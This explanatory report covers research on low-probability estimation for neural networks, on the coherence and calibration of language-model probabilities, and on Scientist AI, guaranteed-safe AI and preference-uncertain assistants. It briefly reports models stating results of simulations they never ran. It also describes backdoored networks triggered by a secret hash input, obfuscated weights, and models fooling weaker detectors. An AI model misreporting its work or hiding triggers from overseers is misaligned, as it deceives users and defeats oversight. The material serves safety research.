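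Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* gives a score of about 1.65 × 10^−6 for the team's version of cumulant propagation. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the team reports a score of about 9.1 × 10^−8 for its structured sampling entry, which is 18 times better. Plain sampling with the full budget would score about 6.5 × 10^−7, between the two. Another entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports switching from an analytic method to an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

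*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's review of the published methods, notes that a final rescoring removed two entries with implausibly low errors. The new Phase 1 leader scored about 1.8 × 10^−8, five times better than Team Puffi, but had not published a method by mid-August.

The networks in Phase 1 were unusually deep for their width, which favoured sampling. The same participant compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling on networks of different widths and depths, using the same amount of computation for each method. With 12 layers, the analytic method did better at every width. At width 256, the two methods did about equally well with 32 layers, but at width 1,024 the analytic method still did better up to at least 48 layers.

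The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured formula is right, the error bound with third-order cumulants is 512 times lower, ignoring constant factors, while the change barely helps sampling.

Cumulant propagation then became competitive. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described an entry that was about tenth on the public leaderboard, with a score of 5.4 × 10^−9, over 200 times better than pure sampling. Claude wrote all the code under the entrant's direction. ARC's published algorithm for third-order cumulants would have needed 3.7 times the computation budget. The entrant reduced this to about a quarter of the budget, mainly by rearranging the calculation to need fewer large matrix multiplications and by compressing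 the terms that came from much earlier layers. A separate shortcut estimates fourth-order terms from covariances, using one fitted number per layer. It roughly halved the error without increasing the computation needed, but why it works is an open question. The entrant did not know what methods the top-ranked teams were using.

A participant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the Phase 2 winners, but no final results appear to have been published by early December. The public scores don't determine the final ranking, which depends on new networks that no entrant has seen. The Alignment Research Center is awarding separate prizes for ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, so a mechanistic method winning one of these prizes would not show that such methods are more accurate.

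### Extending the method to trained networks

Training can create relations that low-order cumulants don't capture. Suppose neurons A and B are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and neuron C is their product. The three neurons have the same averages and covariances as three independent coin tosses, so a method that stops at second order would treat all eight combinations as equally likely, although four never occur. If C were the product of more neurons, the relation would appear only at a higher order. Strong relations of this kind are unlikely in a wide random network, but training may produce them because they are useful.

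ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The plan is to explain random networks first, then update the explanation after each training step to include any new structure. ARC conjectures that the updates need take no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time. In 2025, it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights.

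One idea is to describe a probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC doubts that this works as it stands, because a network could first scramble its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse. A short description of the original weights might then reveal little about the scrambled values the network uses.

Recording the training process is also how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to deal with obfuscated programs. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can tell which of several equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network could be hopeless. A record of training might preserve the structure that the final weights conceal. The method would not help with a network whose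 training nobody recorded, and it has yet to work on a realistic example. An ARC researcher wrote in June 2026 that the group did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

Critics object that estimating very small probabilities in trained networks is extremely hard and may be impossible. Even a correct estimate may not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary, equals a stored value. The best estimate of the probability that it misbehaves on a random input is 1/2^256, which is reasonable as an average over inputs. But whoever planted the trigger has no reason to choose inputs at random, and may have kept a matching one that sets off the misbehaviour at will.

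ARC's June overview points out that the latest public criticism came before much of ARC's current programme, but does not answer that criticism point by point. It argues that sampling is an acceptable way to learn what real input data look like, because nothing has shaped nature to fool us, whereas training may have shaped a model to do so. This argument is convincing for photographs of trees, but less so for messages from people trying to make a model misbehave.

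Even with the right distribution, the estimate covers only what the detector classifies as a catastrophe, and a model more capable than the detector might fool it. ARC hopes eventually to check whether a model's good results arise for the usual reasons. According to the June overview, nobody has stated this idea as a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

The methods could be useful well before they provide trustworthy probabilities. Developers already search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave properly on them, but random search fails when such inputs are very rare. Estimates that correctly ranked some kinds of input as more dangerous than others could guide the search, even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

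## How consistent are the probabilities that current AI models give?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any claim when asked. These probabilities may not be consistent with each other, because a model usually answers each question without seeing its answers to related ones. In 2026 several groups measured how consistent the probabilities are and how well they match actual outcomes.

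### Betting against language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the Dutch book argument to measure how consistent models' probabilities are. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges. The models gave a probability for each range and for every combination of two or three ranges, answering each of these 14 questions in a separate session. The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date), and collected 365,100 responses.

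A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear constraints, then finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit when the stakes total $1. The calculation doesn't depend on what the stock did. Checking coherence can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, but here it is easy because there are only four possible outcomes for one day and 256 for four days.

In one case, a model gave these probabilities:

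- 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or $0.01113. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. Raising each of the first two by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would.

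The average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A bettor could therefore count on a profit of about a fifth of the stake against the worst model. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain even the smallest profit.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier forecasting research that also found that consistency predicts accuracy. A correlation across 15 models doesn't show that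 making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, since better models may do better at both.

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions about joint events involving two stocks raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Extra questions can never lower the profit, because they only give the bettor more options. The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, the probabilities of some joint events had to add up to the probability of one event about a single stock or day. The other sets covered similar events without that relation. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. The model evidently did not account for the extra relation when it answered the questions separately.

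Irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent, possibly because the same note accompanied every question. One of the most harmful notes was from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. If a note like this pulls the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70%, they will add up to more than 1.

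Incoherence almost disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions at once. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with 30 sets of related questions about future events in politics, economics and other areas. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets were open to a Dutch book for almost every model and type of error. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model. These models can evidently apply the simple rules of probability when they see related questions together. However, most users do not ask related questions together, and nobody can list every question related to the one they care about.

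The consistency of a model's probabilities also depends on how they are obtained. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The sums were off by an average of 0.122 when the model wrote down its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability that its next word would be "yes". With the second method, the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, was off by 0.064. A claim that a model "believes" something with 70% probability is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the number.

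### When the model has to infer a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability. If a hidden fact z has several possible values, then

P(X) = the sum, over the values of z, of P(z) × P(X | z).

In one problem, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful (right 85% of the time) or careless (right 55% of the time), and the model has to judge from a source's record which kind it is. The correct probability that one paper, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

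Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate calls, then compared each model's direct answer for P(X) with the sum from its other answers. Potash measured the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which give more weight to changes near 0 and 1. If the sum were 0.307 and the direct answer 0.35, the difference would be about 0.2.

A gap may reflect only sensitivity to wording, so Potash asked some questions in three ways. If the gap scatters around zero as the wording changes, averaging several answers will reduce it. If it stays on the same side of zero, the model's judgments are inconsistent and averaging more answers won't remove it.

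| Model | Average gap | Effect of rewording | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

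(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces as it reasons. The persistent gap comes from a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap.)

For the two most coherent models, the average gap is less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but Gemini's is more persistent. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus, Grok and GLM, the data are compatible with no persistent gap. The persistent gaps mostly go in different directions on different questions, so subtracting a fixed amount would not remove them.

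The models did almost perfectly on simple problems that stated every number. They had the most trouble when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "almost always") and the claim combined several linked parts. On those problems, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku.

A model can also get every part of a calculation right and still get the main question wrong. In one problem, DeepSeek had to estimate what share of 300 batteries would keep their capacity if all of them charged slowly. Its other answers implied the correct 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%, the rate among the batteries that had charged slowly. Most of those came from a production line whose batteries did better with slow charging.

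Within every model, larger gaps were correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. Some connection is inevitable, because when two answers to the same question differ, at least one is wrong. A large gap can still be used as a warning when nobody knows the right answer, but it does not show which answer is less accurate. When the gap was large, the less accurate answer was usually the direct one for Gemini and the sum for Claude Haiku.

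Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they also differ from the others in many other ways. Comparing different wordings of the same question is a better test, and the models' answers were no more coherent with the wordings that led to more reasoning. However, Potash did not vary the amount of reasoning directly, and every model did some reasoning.

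### Updating on new evidence

Filbry and colleagues found a large difference between models with and without reasoning. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior and the exact probabilities governing each experiment, chose experiments one at a time and updated its probabilities after each result. The researchers compared its answers with exact Bayesian ones. They also used the game of 20 questions to check whether a model's probabilities for different animals were consistent with its own judgments of how likely each answer was for each animal.

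Without reasoning, all five open-weight models failed at both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was on average more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian who chose experiments independently. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior in the protein task. In the 20 questions task, the best of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Together with Potash's result, this suggests that a model needs enough reasoning to carry out the calculation, but that more reasoning adds little.

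In a harder version of the protein task, no simple formula gave the probability of a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to average over many hidden attributes. It correctly identified Monte Carlo sampling as the method, but could not carry it out without a way to run code. In that situation, models sometimes reported results from simulations that they had not run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working sampler and almost matched the Bayesian answers.

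These tests were short and stated the rules exactly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied games with incomplete information and found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as the interaction went on.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Finding an inconsistency is easier than deciding which number to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it cannot be more likely. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and this correction makes it wrong.

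The total squared error still falls in this example, from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set never takes it farther from any coherent set, including the true one. But the answer to an individual question may get worse.

Yuan and colleagues try to do better by using the reasons behind each forecast. Their method has three steps:

1. For each question, a language model writes related ones, such as its opposite, alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and stricter or looser versions.
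2. A forecasting system built on GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, answers each question separately and explains its reasoning.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and explanations for a group of related questions and revises each probability. Its training rewards accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

On 1,587 questions from a public forecasting benchmark, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. It reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The alternatives did less well on accuracy:

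| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, yet one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. When the researchers withheld the explanations from their own method, its improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining evidence, and the inconsistencies helped show where the evidence conflicted. The method covers only three kinds of logical relation, which someone must supply, and the resources it requires limit it to small groups of questions.

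### Calibration of reasoning models

Measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence, finds the difference in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages these differences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can score perfectly by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Because that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers also check whether right answers get higher confidence.

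The most demanding test in mathematics used unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to curved spaces. The model gave a probability that it could settle each one, and chose only conjectures where that probability was at least 50%. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled 9 in about three weeks of attempts.

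| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its probabilities were more useful for ranking problems. A solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one 71% of the time, so someone with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems given the highest probabilities. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often treated a plausible first step as if it were a nearly complete proof.

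The model probably appears more overconfident than it is because it chose problems that looked solvable, and such a list will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. It was also forecasting its own success, and a model could be well calibrated about which conjectures are true but still be poor at predicting which ones it can prove.

On easier problems with known answers, some models do much better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a proof task, and far larger ones for other models. Claude Opus 4.5 was correct only 41% of the time, so good calibration does not require high accuracy. On questions that require searching for evidence, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about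 98% confidence in most of its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated.

Training is one likely cause of overconfidence. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and usually reward only correctness. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains that models trained this way tend to be overconfident. A wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it, so the training does not encourage accurate confidence.

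The effect of longer reasoning on calibration is less clear. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning made models from around the start of 2025 more overconfident, especially when they were wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found the opposite tendency in the later GPT-5 family, whose Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to about 0.12 with more. But the improvement is not purely a gain in calibration, because a Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right.

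Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer may measure its confidence better than asking how confident it is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared several methods on 685,000 answers that up to 20 open-weight models gave to science and arithmetic questions, and found that repeated asking was the best calibrated. This method takes more computation, and it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

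### Coherent but wrong

Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. Incoherence is more informative, because it can prove that some probabilities are badly calibrated even when nobody knows the outcomes. In Li and colleagues' test, exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the true frequencies of the labels had to add up to 1. Jev's average probabilities for them added up to 1.14. The three averages must therefore be wrong by at least 0.14 in total, or about 5 percentage points each on average.

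*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) develops this argument into a general method for finding the smallest calibration error consistent with the answers. In tests on four predictors, including Jev, the guaranteed minimum ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. A predictor with a minimum of zero could still be miscalibrated.

Kato also shows that calibrated answers can be incoherent. Suppose an event happens half the time. A model gives the event a probability of 1 when it will happen and 0 when it won't, but always gives its opposite 50%. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities always add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. A developer's claim that a model is calibrated therefore doesn't imply that its answers are coherent.

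### Do stated probabilities guide behaviour?

All these tests measure what a model reports, but its actions could depend on something else. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's choices help predict the outcome even after accounting for its stated probability. If they do, the model made those choices using information that its stated probability left out.

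Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds. For the strongest models, a single number inferred from some of the answers explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the others, and stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of that number. These models' choices usually contained little extra information about the outcome. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on whether the same choice was presented as a bet, a threshold or a set of costs.

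In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to find a key and open a door. They trained simple programs to read the model's beliefs about its position and other facts from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves which positions it preferred. They then calculated how much worse each move was than the best move given those beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.47 to 0.27 on their scale, even though the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

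The information researchers can read from a model's internal activity may not control its actions. When Okcu and colleagues edited that activity, the model's moves changed little, but giving the model part of its reasoning from another decision changed them a lot. In both studies, the model had nothing to gain by misreporting its beliefs, so they offer little evidence about a model that could gain from doing so.

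## What follows for building AI reasoners that can be relied on?

A model that could gain by misreporting its probabilities is hard to rely on, even if those probabilities are coherent. According to *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, current training creates this problem because developers train AI assistants to please people, which gives the assistants a stake in the effects of their answers. LawZero wants to build a system that only predicts and has no such stake.

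### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. That probability is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, given a broad prior and a fixed dataset.

The dataset counts only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements as facts, and records everything else in the form "this person said X on this date". Without this separation, the network could learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true.

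Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. The dataset records the announcement, and "the drug works" becomes a hidden explanation with an unknown truth value. A second network, the Explainer, proposes such explanations, and the Predictor judges how likely they are. Suppose the Predictor gives "the drug works" a probability of 30%. It expects an independent trial to find a benefit with probability 80% if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't. Averaging over the two cases gives

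0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

When there are too many combinations of explanations to add up, the system averages over a random sample of them. The Predictor can also answer directly, which is faster but makes incoherent answers more likely.

Bengio and colleagues require training to minimise an objective that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for any other set of answers, but they do not construct such an objective. They also require that training never reward a prediction for its effects. Suppose a forecast of a bank run can cause one. Publishing a 5% chance keeps savers calm, while publishing a 90% chance starts a panic. Either forecast would be accurate once published. The Predictor should not be biased towards either one, and a separate program chooses between them using written rules that people can audit.

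The design mainly addresses the limit on computing time, by training networks in advance and sampling explanations. The other limits remain. The argument for accuracy assumes that one of the hypotheses is a correct model of the world, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside the world cannot assume this. The answers also depend on the prior, which favours compact theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the design, gives this preference as a reason to expect explanations that people can follow. The target is also logically omniscient, since the exact posterior gives probability 1 to whatever follows from the data. A real Predictor will give many such statements a lower probability, but Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

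Averaging over explanations does not automatically improve accuracy, so LawZero's training would have to produce that improvement. In Potash's tests of seven current models without such training, the averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases.

### If training stops early

No real training run will reach J = 0. Bengio and colleagues prove that the system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior is a good enough guide to danger. Their proof does not guarantee that the system is safe at any particular point where training stops.

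Their main theorem covers every stage of training. It assumes a guardrail, a role in which LawZero also hopes to use Scientist AI to oversee other AI systems. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with staying silent. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm too much overall, as judged by the exact posterior. The theorem is

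P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Suppose we sort randomly initialised Predictors into bands with similar values of J. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short, but nobody can compute C or R directly, so the argument for a low probability depends on the reasons for thinking they are small.

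Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misses the danger in 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

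This figure depends on a presumption of independence, which is doubtful here because a single flaw could cause all the errors. If one Predictor in 1,000 underrates gradual manipulation in general, R is at least 1/1,000, however many messages the harm requires. Neural networks apply what they learn across similar cases, so a shared flaw seems much more likely than 10,000 separate ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. They add that experiments could show that R is too large but not certify that it is small.

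Small risks can also add up. With a limit of 0.01 per answer, 1,000 answers could together raise the log-odds by almost 10, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. A real system would also need a limit on the total. The theorem does not cover misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, or AI agents that use the Predictor as a component.

### Training against Dutch books

Coherence is a more modest goal than matching the posterior, and a developer can measure it without knowing any right answers. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using the best Dutch book against a model as a penalty in training. Suppose the model gives probabilities p1, …, pn to n events. A bettor chooses stakes b1, …, bn, whose sizes add up to at most $1. The penalty is

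L = the maximum, over all such stakes, of the lowest value that Σ bi × (ei − pi) takes in any possible outcome,

where ei is 1 if event i happens and 0 if not. By a theorem of de Finetti's, L is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. A model with zero penalty therefore passes every possible test of coherence on those answers.

Andrews proposes a similar penalty for inconsistent choices. Suppose a model with $10 to spend buys five apples at $2 each when bread costs $1 a loaf. Later it buys five loaves at $2 each when apples cost $1. Both times, it could have bought the other basket for $5, so no fixed preferences explain both purchases if more food is always better. The penalty is 0.5 because the other basket cost half the budget. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

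In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested training of this kind and gave a theorem about why it might be needed. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who says a medicine works and half from one who says it doesn't. The first wrote 80% of the formal text and the second 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will say "it works" with probability 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. If the model trades at those probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket from it for 20 cents that pays $1 if the medicine works, sell it back for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the medicine works. More text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

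It is reasonable for the model to treat style as evidence about the author in its training text. This becomes a problem when people ask it medical questions, because the style of a question is not evidence about medicine. Dragonevskiy concludes that training needs an extra term that compares the model's answers to the same question asked in different forms.

Finding every Dutch book is NP-hard in general, so Dragonevskiy limits the bettor to sets of at most k related statements. For a fixed k, the best bet is quick to find. A larger k exposes more incoherence but takes more computation, as with the degree of a pseudo-distribution. The full training objective is

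error on factual questions + λ × bettor's profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where p is the model's probability for a statement, t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and λ and μ set the weights. The bettor in the experiments used k = 2. It could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats.

Dragonevskiy had planned to drop the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model in a first round of measurements. All four medians were below 0.05, and the highest was 0.024. But bets that compared two formats made an average profit of 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest, so the experiments went ahead and focused on those bets.

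In the first training experiment, which left out the last term of the objective, two of four runs failed. The models became coherent by giving up accuracy, either by answering 50% to everything or by becoming extremely confident without regard to the truth. The last term mostly prevented this. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the bettor's profits on new statements were:

| Training objective | Statement and negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
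|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With the truth term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With the truth term and the bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The truth term accounts for some of the improvement on negations, but only the bettor made answers agree across formats. Accuracy on new factual questions was about the same with the full objective (84.8%) as with factual questions alone (83.2%). A second family of models gave similar results.

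In ordinary text, nobody lists which statements are logically related, so a practical bettor has to find good bets itself. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to choose between four genuine bets and four worthless ones. The share of its money on genuine bets rose from about half to 75%, and the language model it was betting against became about as coherent as before.

The method was less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Other weights avoided this in a few later runs. Before training, the larger model also looked coherent partly because it was nearly certain about almost everything, and certainty satisfies many logical checks automatically.

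All the test statements came from templates, so the results may not carry over to free text. Even if they do, the bettor corrects only contradictions. As Dragonevskiy points out, it would win nothing from someone who believed the Earth was flat, as long as that person's beliefs were coherent.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Training can make errors rarer, but it guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody has tested. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would require a proof before anyone uses a system. It has three parts:

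- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient a drug. The world model is that the body clears at least 10% of the drug each hour. The specification is that the amount in the blood never exceeds 100 units. If the pump adds at most 10 units an hour, the proof is short. An amount of at most 100 falls to at most 90, and the new dose raises it to at most 100.

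This proof covers every situation that fits the world model, including ones no test would reach. It also holds however complicated the controller is, as long as something enforces the limit on doses. An untrusted AI system could write such proofs, because a simple program can check them.

The main objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. A patient with weak kidneys may clear only 5% of the drug each hour. At 10 units an hour, the amount in that patient's blood climbs towards 200. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to this patient. Suppose a better proof limits the chance of an overdose to one in a billion if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk could then be about 1%, and no improvement to the proof would reduce it.

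One reply is that the proof's assumptions are at least explicit, so a doctor can check the patient's kidneys first. Another is to prove safety for a whole set of models. If clearance might be as low as 5%, a limit of 5 units an hour is safe, but patients with healthy kidneys then get half the dose they could have had. These replies are convincing for a pump, whose designers know most of what could go wrong, but much weaker for a system that advises millions of people, since nobody has a reliable model of what effects its advice would have.

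Scientist AI would replace the single world model with a posterior over many. That helps when the data leave several possibilities open, but a danger that the data do not reveal will be missing from the posterior. Specifying harm is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

### Uncertainty about what people want

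Instead of writing a complete specification, developers could build an assistant that is unsure what its user wants and therefore has a reason to ask. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model this as a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a person (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025).

Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to the user with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot asks first and the user judges wrongly 10% of the time, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, so the robot should ask. But a robot that considers only the most likely value calculates that acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 9, because the user might wrongly refuse, so it acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues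 prove that when users are fallible, a robot stays under their supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what they want.

One objection is that this advice is impossible to follow. The robot has to update its beliefs about the user from the user's choices, and Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general, even to approximate.

The reply is that the robot only needs to make the right decision, which may not require accurate probabilities. In the example, asking looks better to the robot if it thinks the action has less than about a 95% chance of being good. The correct probability is 80%, so even a crude approximation would lead it to ask. If it ignores uncertainty, it will make the wrong choice however much computing power it has.

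Learning preferences is also often easier than the worst case. Suppose the user's utility is a weighted sum of known features, the prior on the weights is a bell curve, and the user's chance of choosing an option rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as its advantage grows. The posterior then has a single peak, and fast sampling methods work well on such distributions even with many weights.

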